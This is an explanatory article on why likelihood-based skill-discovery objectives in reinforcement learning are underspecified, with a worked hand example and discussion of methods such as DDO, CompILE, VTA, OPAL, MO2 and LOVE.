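# Underspecification in learned skills: why maximum-likelihood objectives can yield behaviour units that do not help with new tasks

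## Skills, demonstrations and what a likelihood objective asks for

In machine learning, an objective is underspecified when several solutions satisfy it equally well but differ in ways that matter to the user. Skill learning, a branch of reinforcement learning, provides an example small enough to work through by hand. A skill is a reusable behaviour that lasts one or more time steps, such as walking to a door or picking up a cup. Many methods learn skills by fitting a probabilistic model to recordings of earlier behaviour, choosing the model that makes those recordings most probable. But quite different sets of skills can make the recordings equally probable, and only some of them make a new task easier to learn. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem underspecification.

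### Agents, skills and demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one time step at a time. At step t, the agent observes a state sₜ (for example, the positions of the objects in a room), chooses an action aₜ, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means searching for a policy that maximizes reward over time.

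An agent without prior knowledge has to try actions more or less at random. If the only reward comes at the end of a long, exact sequence of actions, the agent may search for a very long time before it has anything to learn from. Skills are one remedy. Fox, Stoica and colleagues argue in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) that a useful skill takes the agent to a valuable state that random single actions would seldom reach, and that exploration can continue from there.

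Skills are usually formalized as options. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), defines an option by a policy, a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states in which the agent may start the option. Many methods let every skill start in any state, which leaves only the policy and the termination function. The definition sets no minimum length, so a skill can perform one primitive action, meaning a single-step action of the original environment, and then stop.

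Researchers commonly give an agent facing a new task the learned skills alongside the primitive actions. Jiang and colleagues train the agent on the union of the two sets. If the agent picks a primitive action, one step passes. If it picks a skill, the skill's own policy chooses the actions until the stopping rule ends it, and then the agent chooses again. Fox and colleagues extend the action set in the same way. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), a high-level agent instead chooses among the discovered options at each decision point. Where the primitive actions stay available, adding skills does not change which behaviours are possible, since, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, primitive actions alone can always represent an optimal policy. The skills change how soon the agent finds a good policy.

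The methods discussed here extract skills from demonstrations instead of relying on designers to write them by hand. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions. In this setting, the recordings include no rewards and no markers showing where one skill ends and the next begins. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) introduces a method, LOKI, for such recordings and tests it in a standard benchmark kitchen environment.

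The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which, as Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: the policy learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. It is also a likelihood method. Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the policy. The log-probability of a whole demonstration is then

log p₀(s₀) + Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

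where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and the last sum describes how the environment responds to actions. Fox and colleagues note that only the middle sum depends on θ. A learner can therefore maximise the likelihood without knowing how the environment works. The result is a single undivided policy, though, and an agent cannot lift a reusable piece out of it.

### A model with hidden skills

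To get skills out of a demonstration, a learner needs an account of how skills could have produced it. The account in Fox and colleagues is typical. At each time step t it runs as follows:

1. A boundary variable mₜ, equal to 1 or 0, settles whether a new skill begins. The first step always begins one, so m₁ = 1.
2. If mₜ = 1, the model draws a skill label zₜ from a distribution over the available skills, which is the prior over skills. If mₜ = 0, the current skill carries on and zₜ = zₜ₋₁.
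3. The skill policy π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ) supplies the action.
4. The environment moves to sₜ₊₁, and the termination rule ψ(sₜ₊₁, zₜ) gives the probability that the skill ends there, in which case mₜ₊₁ = 1.

The demonstration contains the states and actions but not z or m. These are latent variables, which the model infers because the data do not record them. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes nearly the same loop of draws and still treats option discovery as maximising the log-likelihood of demonstrated trajectories.

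Write a for all the actions of a demonstration, s for all its states, and ζ for one complete hidden sequence of labels and boundaries. The probability that the model gives to the recorded actions is

p(a | s) = Σ_ζ p(ζ) · p(a | s, ζ), where p(a | s, ζ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ).

The factor p(a | s, ζ) is the reconstruction likelihood, the probability of the recorded actions given the states and skills. The factor p(ζ) is the probability of the hidden sequence before observing the actions. It comes from the prior over skills and the termination rule, and in some models it also depends on the states. Summing their product over every possible ζ gives the marginal likelihood. In *CompILE*, Kipf, Li and colleagues (2019) write the same sum with boundary positions instead of the 0/1 markers.

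A model can reconstruct recorded actions perfectly and still have a low marginal likelihood. Reconstruction is perfect if some hidden sequence accounts for the actions exactly, but the marginal likelihood is high only if the model also gives such sequences substantial prior probability.

With K skills and T time steps the sum has up to (2K)ᵀ terms. Fox and colleagues get round this with a message-passing algorithm whose cost grows only with K² times T. Models with richer hidden structure usually rely on a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. It needs one more ingredient, an encoder q(ζ | a, s), which looks at a finished demonstration and returns a distribution over the hidden sequences that could have produced it. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q, and then using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives

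log p(a | s) ≥ E_q[log p(a | s, ζ)] − KL(q(ζ | a, s) ‖ p(ζ)).

E_q denotes an average over hidden sequences drawn from the encoder, so the first term is the average log reconstruction likelihood. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The second term lowers the score when the skill sequences inferred from the data are improbable under the prior. If q matches the exact distribution of ζ given the demonstration, the two sides are equal. As Klissarov and colleagues describe, researchers often multiply the KL term by a weight β, which sets how much the prior counts relative to reconstruction.

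Published models differ a good deal in their priors over skill labels, and these differences determine which sets of skills the likelihood can distinguish. Kipf and colleagues draw each label independently, with equal probabilities. Fox and colleagues either let the choice of skill depend on the current state or give each of the K skills probability 1/K. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the next label depends on the current state and the previous label. In the earlier sequence model that they extend, it can depend on all previous labels.

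### Four demonstrations, three sets of skills

The following example is invented for illustration, and its numbers come from hand arithmetic, not a published experiment. An environment has three primitive actions: right, up and pick. Routine A is right, right, pick, and routine B is up, up, pick. The data are four demonstrations, AA, AB, BA and BB, each six actions long. To keep the arithmetic simple, each skill executes a fixed list of actions and then stops, and the states carry no information about which action comes next. Skills in real systems react to the state.

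A decomposition divides the demonstrations into segments and assigns each segment to a skill. Here are three decompositions of the same data.

| Decomposition | Skills | Reconstruction likelihood | Marginal likelihood, history-dependent prior | Marginal likelihood, independent prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per demonstration | AA, AB, BA, BB | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One skill per routine | A, B | 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
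| One skill per time step | right, up, pick | 1 | 1/4 | (1/3)⁶ = 1/729 |

All three reconstruct the data perfectly, because the skill labels determine every action. Exactly one hidden sequence fits each demonstration, so the demonstration's marginal likelihood is the prior probability of that sequence. The sequence consists of one choice among four skills if there is one skill per demonstration, and two choices between A and B if there is one skill per routine.

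In the single-step version, the probability of the demonstration depends on how much of the label history the prior can use. If the prior can use the whole history, it can give right and up a probability of 1/2 each at the first step, repeat the chosen label, follow the repeat with pick, and start again. Only two of the six choices are uncertain, so the demonstration gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. All the knowledge of the routines has then moved from the skills to the prior. If the prior draws each label independently, the best choice is 1/3 each for right, up and pick, because each makes up a third of the data. Six draws then give 1/729. A prior that uses only the previous label gives a result in between. After a right, for example, another right and a pick are equally likely. All six choices have probability 1/2, so the demonstration gets 1/64.

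The probabilities of four different demonstrations add up to at most 1, and their product is largest when each is 1/4, so no model can achieve a higher likelihood on these data. Under a history-dependent prior, the three decompositions all reach this maximum, and neither a better training algorithm nor a larger network would distinguish them by likelihood. More generally, as Alemi, Poole and colleagues observe in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017), maximum likelihood amounts to bringing the model's distribution over the data as close as possible to the observed one, and that closeness does not depend on how the model uses its latent variables.

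With an exact encoder, decompositions that tie on likelihood also tie on the ELBO. For each decomposition that reaches a likelihood of 1/4, the reconstruction term is log 1 = 0 and the KL term is log 4, so the ELBO is about −1.39 in natural logarithms. The single-step version with an independent prior has an ELBO of −6.59. Weighting the KL term by β scales this difference by β, from 5.21 at β = 1 to 0.52 at β = 0.1. At β = 0 only the reconstruction term is left, and the three decompositions tie whatever the prior.

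How well the likelihood distinguishes between decompositions therefore depends on the prior. With a flexible prior, all three score equally. An independent prior rules out the single-step skills, but whole-demonstration skills still score the same as routines, although one set has four members and the other has two. The likelihood includes no penalty for the number or length of the skills themselves. That penalty is part of the description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the data with a model, including the bits for the model itself. Jiang and colleagues base their remedy on a different part of the description length, the bits needed to send the sequence of skill labels.

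Jiang and colleagues call the two extremes in the table degenerate solutions, meaning that they score well but are of little use as a set of skills. Murphy describes the same two extremes in methods that learn options from reward rather than by maximising likelihood. The high-level controller may switch options at almost every step, or run a single option for the entire task. The explanation for constant switching is similar, since the best policy does not need extended options and the reward does not favour them.

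### A new task

The agent now faces a task that is not among the demonstrations. It must perform ABA, which takes nine primitive actions, and stop there. It receives a reward only for the complete sequence. At the start it knows nothing about the task and chooses with equal probability among all its primitive actions and skills. Once it begins a skill, it carries it through to the end.

With routine skills, the agent has five choices (three primitive actions and two skills). It can produce routine A by choosing that skill, with probability 1/5, or by choosing its three primitive actions in order, with probability (1/5)³. The total probability is 26/125, or about 0.21, and it is the same for routine B. Three routines in a row have probability (26/125)³, or about 1 in 111.

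With whole-demonstration skills, the agent has seven options each time it chooses. It can pick the skill AB and then produce the last A from primitives, or produce the first A from primitives and then pick BA. Each route takes four correct choices. Including the chance of producing all nine actions from primitives, the total probability is 2 × (1/7)⁴ + (1/7)⁹, about 1 in 1,200.

Single-step skills only duplicate the primitive actions. Two of the agent's six choices produce the right action at any step, so its chance of taking nine right actions in a row is (1/3)⁹, or 1 in 19,683, the same as with no skills.

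If the agent starts over after each failure, these odds mean it needs about 111, 1,200 and 19,683 attempts on average to get its first reward. The three sets of skills have the same likelihood under a history-dependent prior, yet the agent needs nearly 180 times as many attempts with the worst set as with the best. Real agents explore less crudely, but they too have little to learn from until they get a first reward.

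How the skill sets rank depends on the task as well as on the skills. If the new task had been AB, an agent with whole-demonstration skills would have succeeded about once in 7 attempts, and an agent with routine skills about once in 23. The ranking also depends on when the task ends. If ABA ended as soon as the ninth action was complete, the agent could choose AB and then AA, the environment would cut off the second skill halfway, and whole-demonstration skills would do better, succeeding about once in 24 attempts. Without that rule, routine skills do better on ABA because the task requires a piece shorter than any demonstration, but the four demonstrations do not show whether future tasks will be like this. Only the single-step skills are no help in any of these cases.

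### Four kinds of failure

Learned skills can fail to help with a new task for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. Small changes to the same example illustrate the differences between these reasons.

An objective is underspecified when several solutions reach its best value but differ in something the user cares about. The three decompositions under a history-dependent prior are a pure case. Training may return the routines or single steps, depending on things outside the objective, such as the starting values of the parameters or the design of the network. Inductive bias is the general name for whatever leads a learner to one solution over others that fit equally well. Fixing underspecification requires adding a criterion other than fit to the data for choosing among these solutions.

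A misspecified objective, by contrast, favours the wrong skills. Suppose that a designer, worried about single-step skills, multiplies the likelihood by 1/10 for every skill after the first in a demonstration. Whole-demonstration skills keep their likelihood of 1/4, routines fall to 1/40, and single-step skills fall to 1/400,000. This breaks the tie, so perfect training now reliably produces whole-demonstration skills. A user who wanted routines is worse off than before, when there was some chance of getting them. Klissarov and colleagues warn of a similar problem, noting that an ill-chosen prior can make the optimum of the ELBO itself degenerate. Such an objective is a proxy that no longer matches the designer's goal, and the repair is to change the objective.

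Optimisation fails when the objective ranks the solutions as the user would but training stops at a poor one. With an independent prior, a learner that ends up with single-step skills has reached only 1/729 when 1/4 was available. Jiang and colleagues had this problem with their own objective. Skills of a single action score poorly on it, but they are local optima, which no small change improves, and training had difficulty leaving them. When a good solution is known, comparing its score on the objective with the trained solution's shows what went wrong. If the good solution scores higher, the search failed. If the scores are equal, the objective is underspecified. If the good solution scores lower, either the objective is misspecified or the data are misleading.

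A dataset is misleading when it is too small to show what the user wants the model to learn. Suppose that only AA and BB had been recorded. With an independent prior, two whole-demonstration skills give each recording a probability of 1/2, while routine skills give it 1/4 because they assign half their probability to AB and BA, which never occur. The likelihood now favours the whole-demonstration skills, which is reasonable on this evidence because nothing in the recordings suggests that B can follow A. The risk grows with the number of latent variables. Fox and colleagues caution that hierarchies with many levels can have so many latent variables that the available data are not enough to learn such an expressive policy.

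More data fixes scarcity but not underspecification. Recording AB and BA as well gives the routine skills the same likelihood as the whole-demonstration skills again, but no higher. Recording longer sequences doesn't help either. With all eight sequences of three routines, from AAA to BBB, eight whole-demonstration skills give each recording a probability of 1/8, and two routine skills give it (1/2)³, which is also 1/8.

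## How skill learners trained by likelihood settle what the objective leaves open

When neither the likelihood nor more data singles out one decomposition, published skill learners usually rely on a setting that the designer fixes before training, such as the number of skills, the number of segments in a demonstration or the length of a segment. Papers tend to list these settings among the implementation details, although the settings specify much of what a skill should look like.

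### DDO and the number of options

Discovery of Deep Options (DDO), a 2017 method by Fox and colleagues, maximises the marginal likelihood of a model with hidden options. Each option's policy and stopping rule are neural networks, as is the high-level policy that chooses among the options. Training alternates between two steps. The first runs a forward and a backward pass over each demonstration to compute the probability that each option was active at each time step and the probability that it ended there. The second takes a gradient step to adjust the networks, weighting every recorded action by these probabilities. Fox and colleagues compare this to soft clustering, because each time step belongs partly to each option, and each option's policy moves towards the actions of the steps that belong to it.

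Two degenerate solutions remain possible. Fox and colleagues point out in an appendix that a single option can reproduce any policy and never stop if its network is expressive enough. At the other extreme, with one option per primitive action, the high-level policy can choose every action itself. How long options last therefore depends on how much each network can represent. In a grid world with four rooms, they kept the networks tiny, with one hidden layer of two units, and allowed four options. Two of the learned options moved the agent between the upper and lower rooms, and the other two moved it from side to side.

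Fox and colleagues also tried a high-level policy that always picks each option with equal probability. Like the independent prior in the four-demonstration example, this policy cannot store knowledge about which option should come next. When they trained the high-level policy instead, one option specialised in crossing a narrow corridor, and the agent needed three options rather than two to reach one of the rooms. They caution that this is not firm evidence for the simpler policy. With one level of options, agents learned faster using options trained alongside a learned high-level policy, but with more levels, they learned faster using options trained with the equal-probability policy.

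The likelihood also left the number of options open. Fox and colleagues tuned this number based on how well a reinforcement learning agent performed with the resulting options, so their method used some information about usefulness.

Even with the number of options fixed, the starting point of training affected which options were learned. In another grid world, with two rooms and two options, one option led out of the left room and the other out of the right room. Fox and colleagues then grouped the recorded state–action pairs into clusters and trained each option on one cluster before running DDO. This produced one option that led from either room to the centre and another that led from the centre into either room. They argue that the second pair of options may be easier to plan with because its stopping rule is simpler. They don't report likelihoods for either pair, so the likelihoods may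 be equal, or one pair may be a local optimum.

### CompILE: how many segments and how long

In CompILE (Kipf et al.), the user sets the number of segments, M. A recurrent network reads the demonstration, chooses where the first segment ends and gives that segment a label. It then masks the segment and repeats the procedure on the rest, M times in all. A decoder reconstructs each segment's actions from its label and the states. Training maximises the ELBO, using soft boundaries spread over several time steps because a hard boundary gives no gradient.

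The model also has a prior over segment length. An option checks in every state whether to stop. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) explains that CompILE instead draws a segment's length when the segment begins. The length comes from a Poisson distribution, a distribution over whole numbers, with mean λ. Kipf and colleagues write that this prior helps to avoid single-step segments and a single segment that covers the whole sequence. They set λ to 3 in all their experiments.

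The four-demonstration example shows how such a prior breaks a tie. The demonstration AB is six actions long, and we set M to 2. The last segment must end where the demonstration ends, so only the length of the first segment can vary, from 0 to 6 steps (CompILE allows empty segments). As before, we assume that every skill runs through its full list of actions. With routine skills, the first segment must have length 3, which has probability 0.23 when λ is 3. With whole-demonstration skills, one segment is empty and the other has length 6, so the first has length 0 or 6, which has probability 0.10. The labels contribute a factor of 1/4 in both cases. The marginal likelihood is therefore 0.058 for the routine skills and 0.026 for the whole-demonstration skills.

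With λ = 6, the figures become 0.037 and 0.067, and the objective favours the whole-demonstration skills. Reconstruction is perfect in every case, and only the designer's guess about how long a skill lasts has changed. Single-step skills are impossible under either value of λ because they would need six segments.

In their own experiments, Kipf and colleagues found that the number of segments mattered more than the exact value of λ, which made little difference. They tested different numbers of segments on a simulated two-joint arm that must touch three coloured targets in a given order, so the correct number is 3. The table gives the share of boundaries that the model placed exactly right and the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found.

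| Setting | Boundaries exactly right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| M = 3 | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| M = 4 | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| M = 5 | 29.8% | 47.3% |
| M = 3, with the correct skill labels supplied in training | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The first three rows use the same recordings and the same formula for the reconstruction term, but the model divides the recordings differently. When given too many segments, it often places the extra boundaries at the end of the sequence, where they do no harm, but it sometimes splits a subtask in two. Kipf and colleagues do not report the likelihood reached at each setting. The ablation therefore shows that the number of segments, M, changes the skills, but not that the different segmentations reach the same likelihood.

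The last row shows that the model can represent the right boundaries. Without the labels, it misses more than a third of them even when M is correct, so either the right boundaries do not score higher under the objective or training does not reach them. Training seems to be at least part of the problem. Lowering the temperature, which controls how soft the boundaries and labels are during training, from 1 to 0.1 reduced the F1 score from 74.3% to 55.3%. The same change had no effect when Kipf and colleagues supplied the labels or the boundaries.

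Setting M to 1 makes each skill cover a whole demonstration. Kipf and colleagues used this version as a baseline in a grid world where an agent visits or picks up objects in a prescribed order. They trained the baseline and a segmented model on demonstrations of three subtasks, then gave the learned skills to new agents, some of which had to complete lists of five. In the hardest setting, the agent received a reward only after completing the entire list. Only the agent with segmented skills succeeded at all of these tasks. The baseline had 128 skill labels and the segmented model had 10, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of M, but the extra labels did not make up for the missing segmentation.

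Even the right number of segments does not determine what the labels mean. The subtasks in the grid world differed by type of object, such as picking up one kind and then another, but the labels CompILE learned corresponded mostly to locations.

### VTA and limits on segmentation

*Variational Temporal Abstraction* (Kim, Ahn and Bengio, 2019) presents a related model, VTA, for sequences of images. A boundary variable again marks where one segment ends and the next begins, and each segment has a descriptor, here a list of eight numbers. A further latent state at each time step produces the image. One network infers all the boundaries at once, others infer the descriptors and states, and training maximises the ELBO.

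VTA's prior over descriptors is history-dependent, and all three decompositions tied under this kind of prior in the four-demonstration example. Kim and colleagues add two limits to the boundary prior. Once a sequence has reached a maximum number of segments, the probability of another boundary is 0. Otherwise, once a segment has reached a maximum length, the probability of a boundary is 1. In all other cases, a network sets the probability.

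Kim and colleagues tested the model on short films of two balls that change colour when they hit a wall. Each film had 20 frames, and the model was limited to five segments of at most ten frames each. It learned to begin a new segment when a ball bounced or changed colour. Without the limits, it failed to divide the films sensibly and became a flat model, which treats every time step alike. They give no ELBO values for this comparison.

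In a separate experiment, VTA and a flat model learned from a million frames recorded in a three-dimensional maze and reached a similar ELBO. VTA had made each hallway a segment, so an agent planning with it could imagine its route one hallway at a time. When the agent had to find a goal within 100 steps, VTA did significantly better than the flat model for the same amount of computation. This result comes close to showing that models with equal likelihoods can differ in usefulness. However, the two models have different architectures, and similar lower bounds do not guarantee equal likelihoods.

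When Jiang and colleagues adapted VTA to recorded actions, they fixed the number of discrete skills at K and, during training, blocked any boundary that would end a skill after fewer than three steps. This minimum length keeps training away from the local optima that single-action skills create, and they removed it after training.

### Fixed windows: OPAL and SPiRL

Two methods from 2020 do not learn the boundaries between skills. *OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) cuts the recordings into windows of c steps, with c = 10 in most experiments. An encoder summarises each window as a vector z, usually of eight numbers. A decoder reconstructs the actions from z and the states, and a prior network is trained to predict z from the window's first state alone. On a new task, the high-level policy chooses a new z every c steps. The fixed length prevents skills from shrinking to one step or growing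 to fill a demonstration, even if either would give a higher likelihood.

The windows do not rule out another degenerate solution, in which all skills behave identically. Ajay and colleagues explain that if a single policy could have produced all the data, a model can reach the maximum likelihood while ignoring z. To counter this, they weight the KL term by β = 0.1. The low weight reduces the penalty for giving different windows different values of z, which helps reconstruction. At β = 1 the objective would be the ordinary ELBO, so they deliberately depart from maximum likelihood, on the grounds that it may not help with downstream tasks.

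Ajay and colleagues compare skills learned from ten-step windows with skills learned from one-step windows. The task is to steer a simulated four-legged robot from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner, using recordings of undirected movement. The high-level policy learns from these recordings with conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that works on stored data. The robot reached the goal in 81.1% of trials with ten-step skills, 55.3% with one-step skills and 53.7% without any skills, so the one-step skills added almost nothing, as in the four-demonstration example. The reconstruction term is a sum over recorded actions at both window lengths, although the paper does not report its values. Reducing z from eight numbers to four lowered success from 81.1% to 68.7%, while increasing it to sixteen gave 81.3%.

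Longer windows are not always better, because they are harder to reconstruct. Ajay and colleagues bound how much performance an agent can lose by acting through the learned skills, and the bound grows with the reconstruction error. They took c = 10 from earlier work on hierarchical reinforcement learning and left better ways of choosing c to future research.

A fixed window also places boundaries without regard to the behaviour. Cutting the four demonstrations AA, AB, BA and BB into two-step windows would produce six different skills, including "pick, right" and "up, pick", and none of the six is a routine. Three-step windows would recover A and B exactly, but only a designer who already knew the length of the routines would choose them.

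The other fixed-window method, SPiRL, addresses a problem that appears after the skills have been learned. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020) observe that a larger collection of recordings yields more skills, and that an agent then has trouble exploring them all. They train a prior over skills together with the skills and use it to guide the agent on the new task. In their navigation and robot manipulation experiments, this prior was essential for transfer from rich datasets.

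Recent methods still depend on such choices. LOKI, the method in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, builds on OPAL's windows and adds labels that identify the task in each recording. It merges neighbouring segments that fall into the same cluster and requires all recordings of a task to follow the same sequence of skills. This requirement is a strong assumption about the demonstrators that does not follow from maximizing the likelihood of their actions.

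### The same collapse under reward

Methods that learn options from reward can end at the same two extremes, as Murphy observed. In the option-critic architecture (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017), an agent learns its options' policies and stopping rules together with its high-level policy by following the gradient of expected reward. Salter, Wulfmeier and colleagues note in *MO2* (2022), citing Harb and colleagues (2018), that without further constraints the agent often learns to switch options at every time step. This maximises flexibility and return on the training task but makes the options less reusable.

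The drift occurs because, in any state, continuing the current option is never worth more than switching to the best available option, since the current option is itself one of the candidates. The reward therefore never discourages stopping, and it favours stopping whenever another option looks slightly better. The drift can also go the other way. If one option's policy is expressive enough to solve the task alone, developing the others earns the agent no extra reward.

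Harb and colleagues proposed a deliberation cost, a penalty subtracted from the agent's reward each time it switches options. An agent that maximises the remaining reward leaves an option only when another is better by more than the penalty. Suppose completing ABA earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.05. An agent using nine single-step skills switches eight times and ends with 0.60. With three routines, it switches twice and ends with 0.90. With a single option that performs all nine actions, it never switches and ends with 1.00.

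The penalty on switching discourages constant switching, but it also pushes the agent towards relying on a single option. The factor of 1/10 per additional skill, which made the objective in the earlier example misspecified, pushes in the same direction. A designer must make the penalty large enough that options last, but small enough that the agent keeps using several of them. The right size depends on the scale of the rewards and on how much the options differ.

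Model-Based Offline Options (MO2), a method by Salter and colleagues, learns options from recordings by maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions plus a term for predictability. A second model predicts the state in which an option will end, given the option, its starting state and its first action. The predictability term is the log-probability of the actual end states under this model, summed over all the options used in an episode.

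The sum penalises both very long and very short options. An option that runs through several points where behaviour could branch has an uncertain end state, so the log-probability of that state is low. Very short options have predictable end states, but an episode then contains many of them, and Salter and colleagues ensure that every prediction carries some uncertainty, so each additional switch lowers the total. The best compromise is to switch at bottleneck states, such as doors or junctions, where many routes meet and diverge. On a long-horizon maze task with sparse rewards, agents with these options far outperformed those trained with the other methods tested.

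Predictability does not settle every case. In the four-demonstration example, each whole-demonstration skill ends in a predictable state, and each demonstration needs only one option. If every switch between options adds the same small uncertainty, MO2's objective favours these skills over the routines. This changes only when there are so few options that one has to cover demonstrations that start alike and end differently. MO2, too, uses a fixed number of options.

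### How researchers judge the result

Some of these papers compare the learned segments with human annotations. Fox and colleagues ran DDO on recordings of surgeons operating a robot, and 72% of its boundaries had exactly one expert annotation within a 300-millisecond window, compared with 14% for random guessing. Such a score shows that the model has found structure people recognise, but it does not measure whether the segments help an agent with a new task.

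In their 2025 survey, Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what makes temporal structure good. They organise methods by their benefits to an agent: better exploration, easier identification of the decisions that led to a reward, transfer to new situations, and behaviour that people can interpret. They weigh these benefits against the reward the agent finally achieves, the amount of data it needs and the computation it uses. The likelihood of the demonstrations is not one of these criteria.

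Klissarov and colleagues also count the resources used to discover the skills, which an agent has to make up for by using the skills for long enough. By that standard, the search for good settings should count too. Fox and colleagues tuned the number of options by the performance of trained agents, and every agent they trained for this purpose used experience that a learner without skills could have used on the task itself.

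## Equal likelihood, different skills: the compression experiments of Jiang and colleagues

Limiting the number or length of segments works well when a designer already knows roughly what a skill looks like. Jiang and colleagues looked for a criterion that requires less prior knowledge. Their method, LOVE (from *Learning Options via Compression*), keeps the likelihood objective and adds a preference for skills that make the demonstrations shorter to describe.

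### A test with coloured frames

The first experiment compares LOVE with VTA, the image-sequence model it builds on. The data, called Simple Colors, are sequences of single-coloured frames composed of a few repeating patterns, so the experimenters know where each pattern begins. Jiang and colleagues removed VTA's limits on the number and length of segments, because these limits give the model strong hints that a designer often cannot supply. They allowed ten skill labels.

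| | VTA | LOVE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (negative ELBO, lower is better) | 2868 | 2838 |
| Boundary F1 score | 0.82 ± 0.13 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| Code length, in nats | 7.58 | 6.34 |

The F1 scores are averages over five training runs, shown with their spread. The code length is the average amount of information needed to transmit the skill labels of one sequence, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The shortest possible code for these data takes 6.32 nats. LOVE's code length is very close to this minimum, and VTA's is about 20% longer than LOVE's.

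The two losses differ by about 1%. VTA's F1 score also varies much more from run to run, as one would expect if the likelihood does not determine the boundaries and they depend on the starting point instead. But LOVE has the slightly better loss, which suggests that VTA's training failed to find the best solution under the original objective. That failure may account for part of the difference between the two methods.

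LOVE's code is nearly optimal even though its skill boundaries are not, probably because the code length depends on how many skills a sequence contains and how often each occurs, but not on where they begin. A model could start every pattern one frame late without changing either quantity.

The result also depends on λ, the weight on the compression term. Jiang and colleagues tested five fixed weights and an automatic adjustment on Simple Colors and on a second dataset, Conditional Colors.

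| Weight λ | F1, Simple Colors | F1, Conditional Colors |
|---|---|---|
| VTA, no compression term | 0.82 ± 0.13 | 0.83 ± 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.27 | 0.84 ± 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.21 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.08 |
| Adjusted automatically | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |

Jiang and colleagues describe performance as stable within a factor of three of λ = 0.1. That is generous for Simple Colors, where the score at λ = 0.03 varies widely and is no better than VTA's. Their automatic adjustment of λ is much more convincing. It needs only a ceiling on the loss, which they suggest setting about 5% above the loss of a model trained without compression. Most designers can find that ceiling by training once, whereas they would have to know the right number of segments already.

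A margin of 5% is wider than the 1% gap between the two models in the first table. LOVE therefore allows the model to have a slightly lower likelihood if its code is shorter, rather than only using code length to break exact ties.

### From a message to an objective

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle for choosing between models, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It recommends the model with the shortest description length:

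total length = L(model) + L(data | model).

LOVE's compression term comes from the second part, the number of bits needed to send the data to a receiver who already has the model. Suppose the sender and receiver both have the learned skills, and the sender wants the receiver to be able to repeat a demonstration. Jiang and colleagues calculate the number of bits as follows.

1. The sender transmits a label only when a new skill begins. Until then the receiver carries on with the current skill. In the notation of the earlier model, a label goes out at step t only if the boundary variable mₜ is 1.
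2. An efficient code spends −log p(z) on a label z that has probability p(z), so common labels get short codewords. The average cost of a demonstration is therefore −E[Σₜ mₜ log p(zₜ)].
3. Sender and receiver may agree on any distribution p in advance. Let p\*(z) be the actual share of label z among all the labels sent, and let n be the average number of skills in a demonstration. The cost under p is n · [H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)], where H is entropy, the average information in one label.
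4. The KL term is zero only if p equals p\*, so the best choice is to code each label according to its actual frequency.

The compression term is then

L_CL = n · H(p\*),

the number of skills per demonstration times the entropy of the skills. For example, if A makes up three quarters of the labels and B one quarter, the entropy is 0.81 bits, and a demonstration of two skills costs 1.62 bits. A code that treated A and B as equally likely would cost 2 bits.

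The model can lower this term by using fewer, longer skills or by reusing the same few skills, which makes the labels more predictable. Either approach would encourage a learner to extract pieces that many demonstrations share.

Minimising this term alone, though, can produce a useless skill. In the four-demonstration example, a single skill that chooses right, up or pick at random needs no message at all, because there is only one possible label. But it would give each demonstration a probability of only (1/3)⁶, or 1/729. LOVE therefore minimises the message length subject to a ceiling on the loss, so that the skills still reproduce the demonstrations. In the grid-world experiment, λ starts at zero and rises by a tiny step after each update in which the loss is below the ceiling. When the loss is above the ceiling, λ falls by the same amount.

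This term resembles a prior. If reconstruction is perfect, each demonstration has one hidden sequence, and boundaries add nothing to the message length, then that length equals the negative log marginal likelihood under a prior that draws each label independently, with probabilities that match the label frequencies. Like that prior, LOVE's code cannot use the previous label to encode the next one in fewer bits, so single-step skills take many bits to send.

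Jiang and colleagues suggest that LOVE can be understood as optimising the prior directly, but they leave open whether their compression term has an exact counterpart in Bayesian inference. One obstacle is that the code length does not include the bits needed to encode the boundaries. They also explain that an efficient code is not enough to produce useful latent variables, because a model with as many latent variables as the data have dimensions can copy the data into them and still transmit the data efficiently. The prior therefore has to favour the kind of structure that the designer wants.

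In the grid world, Jiang and colleagues set the weight on the ELBO's own KL term to zero, since adding it often prevented the model from reproducing the actions. This left only the ELBO's reconstruction term, which cannot separate decompositions that reproduce the actions equally well. The choice between them therefore depended entirely on the compression term and the limits built into the model.

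### What the code costs in the four-demonstration example

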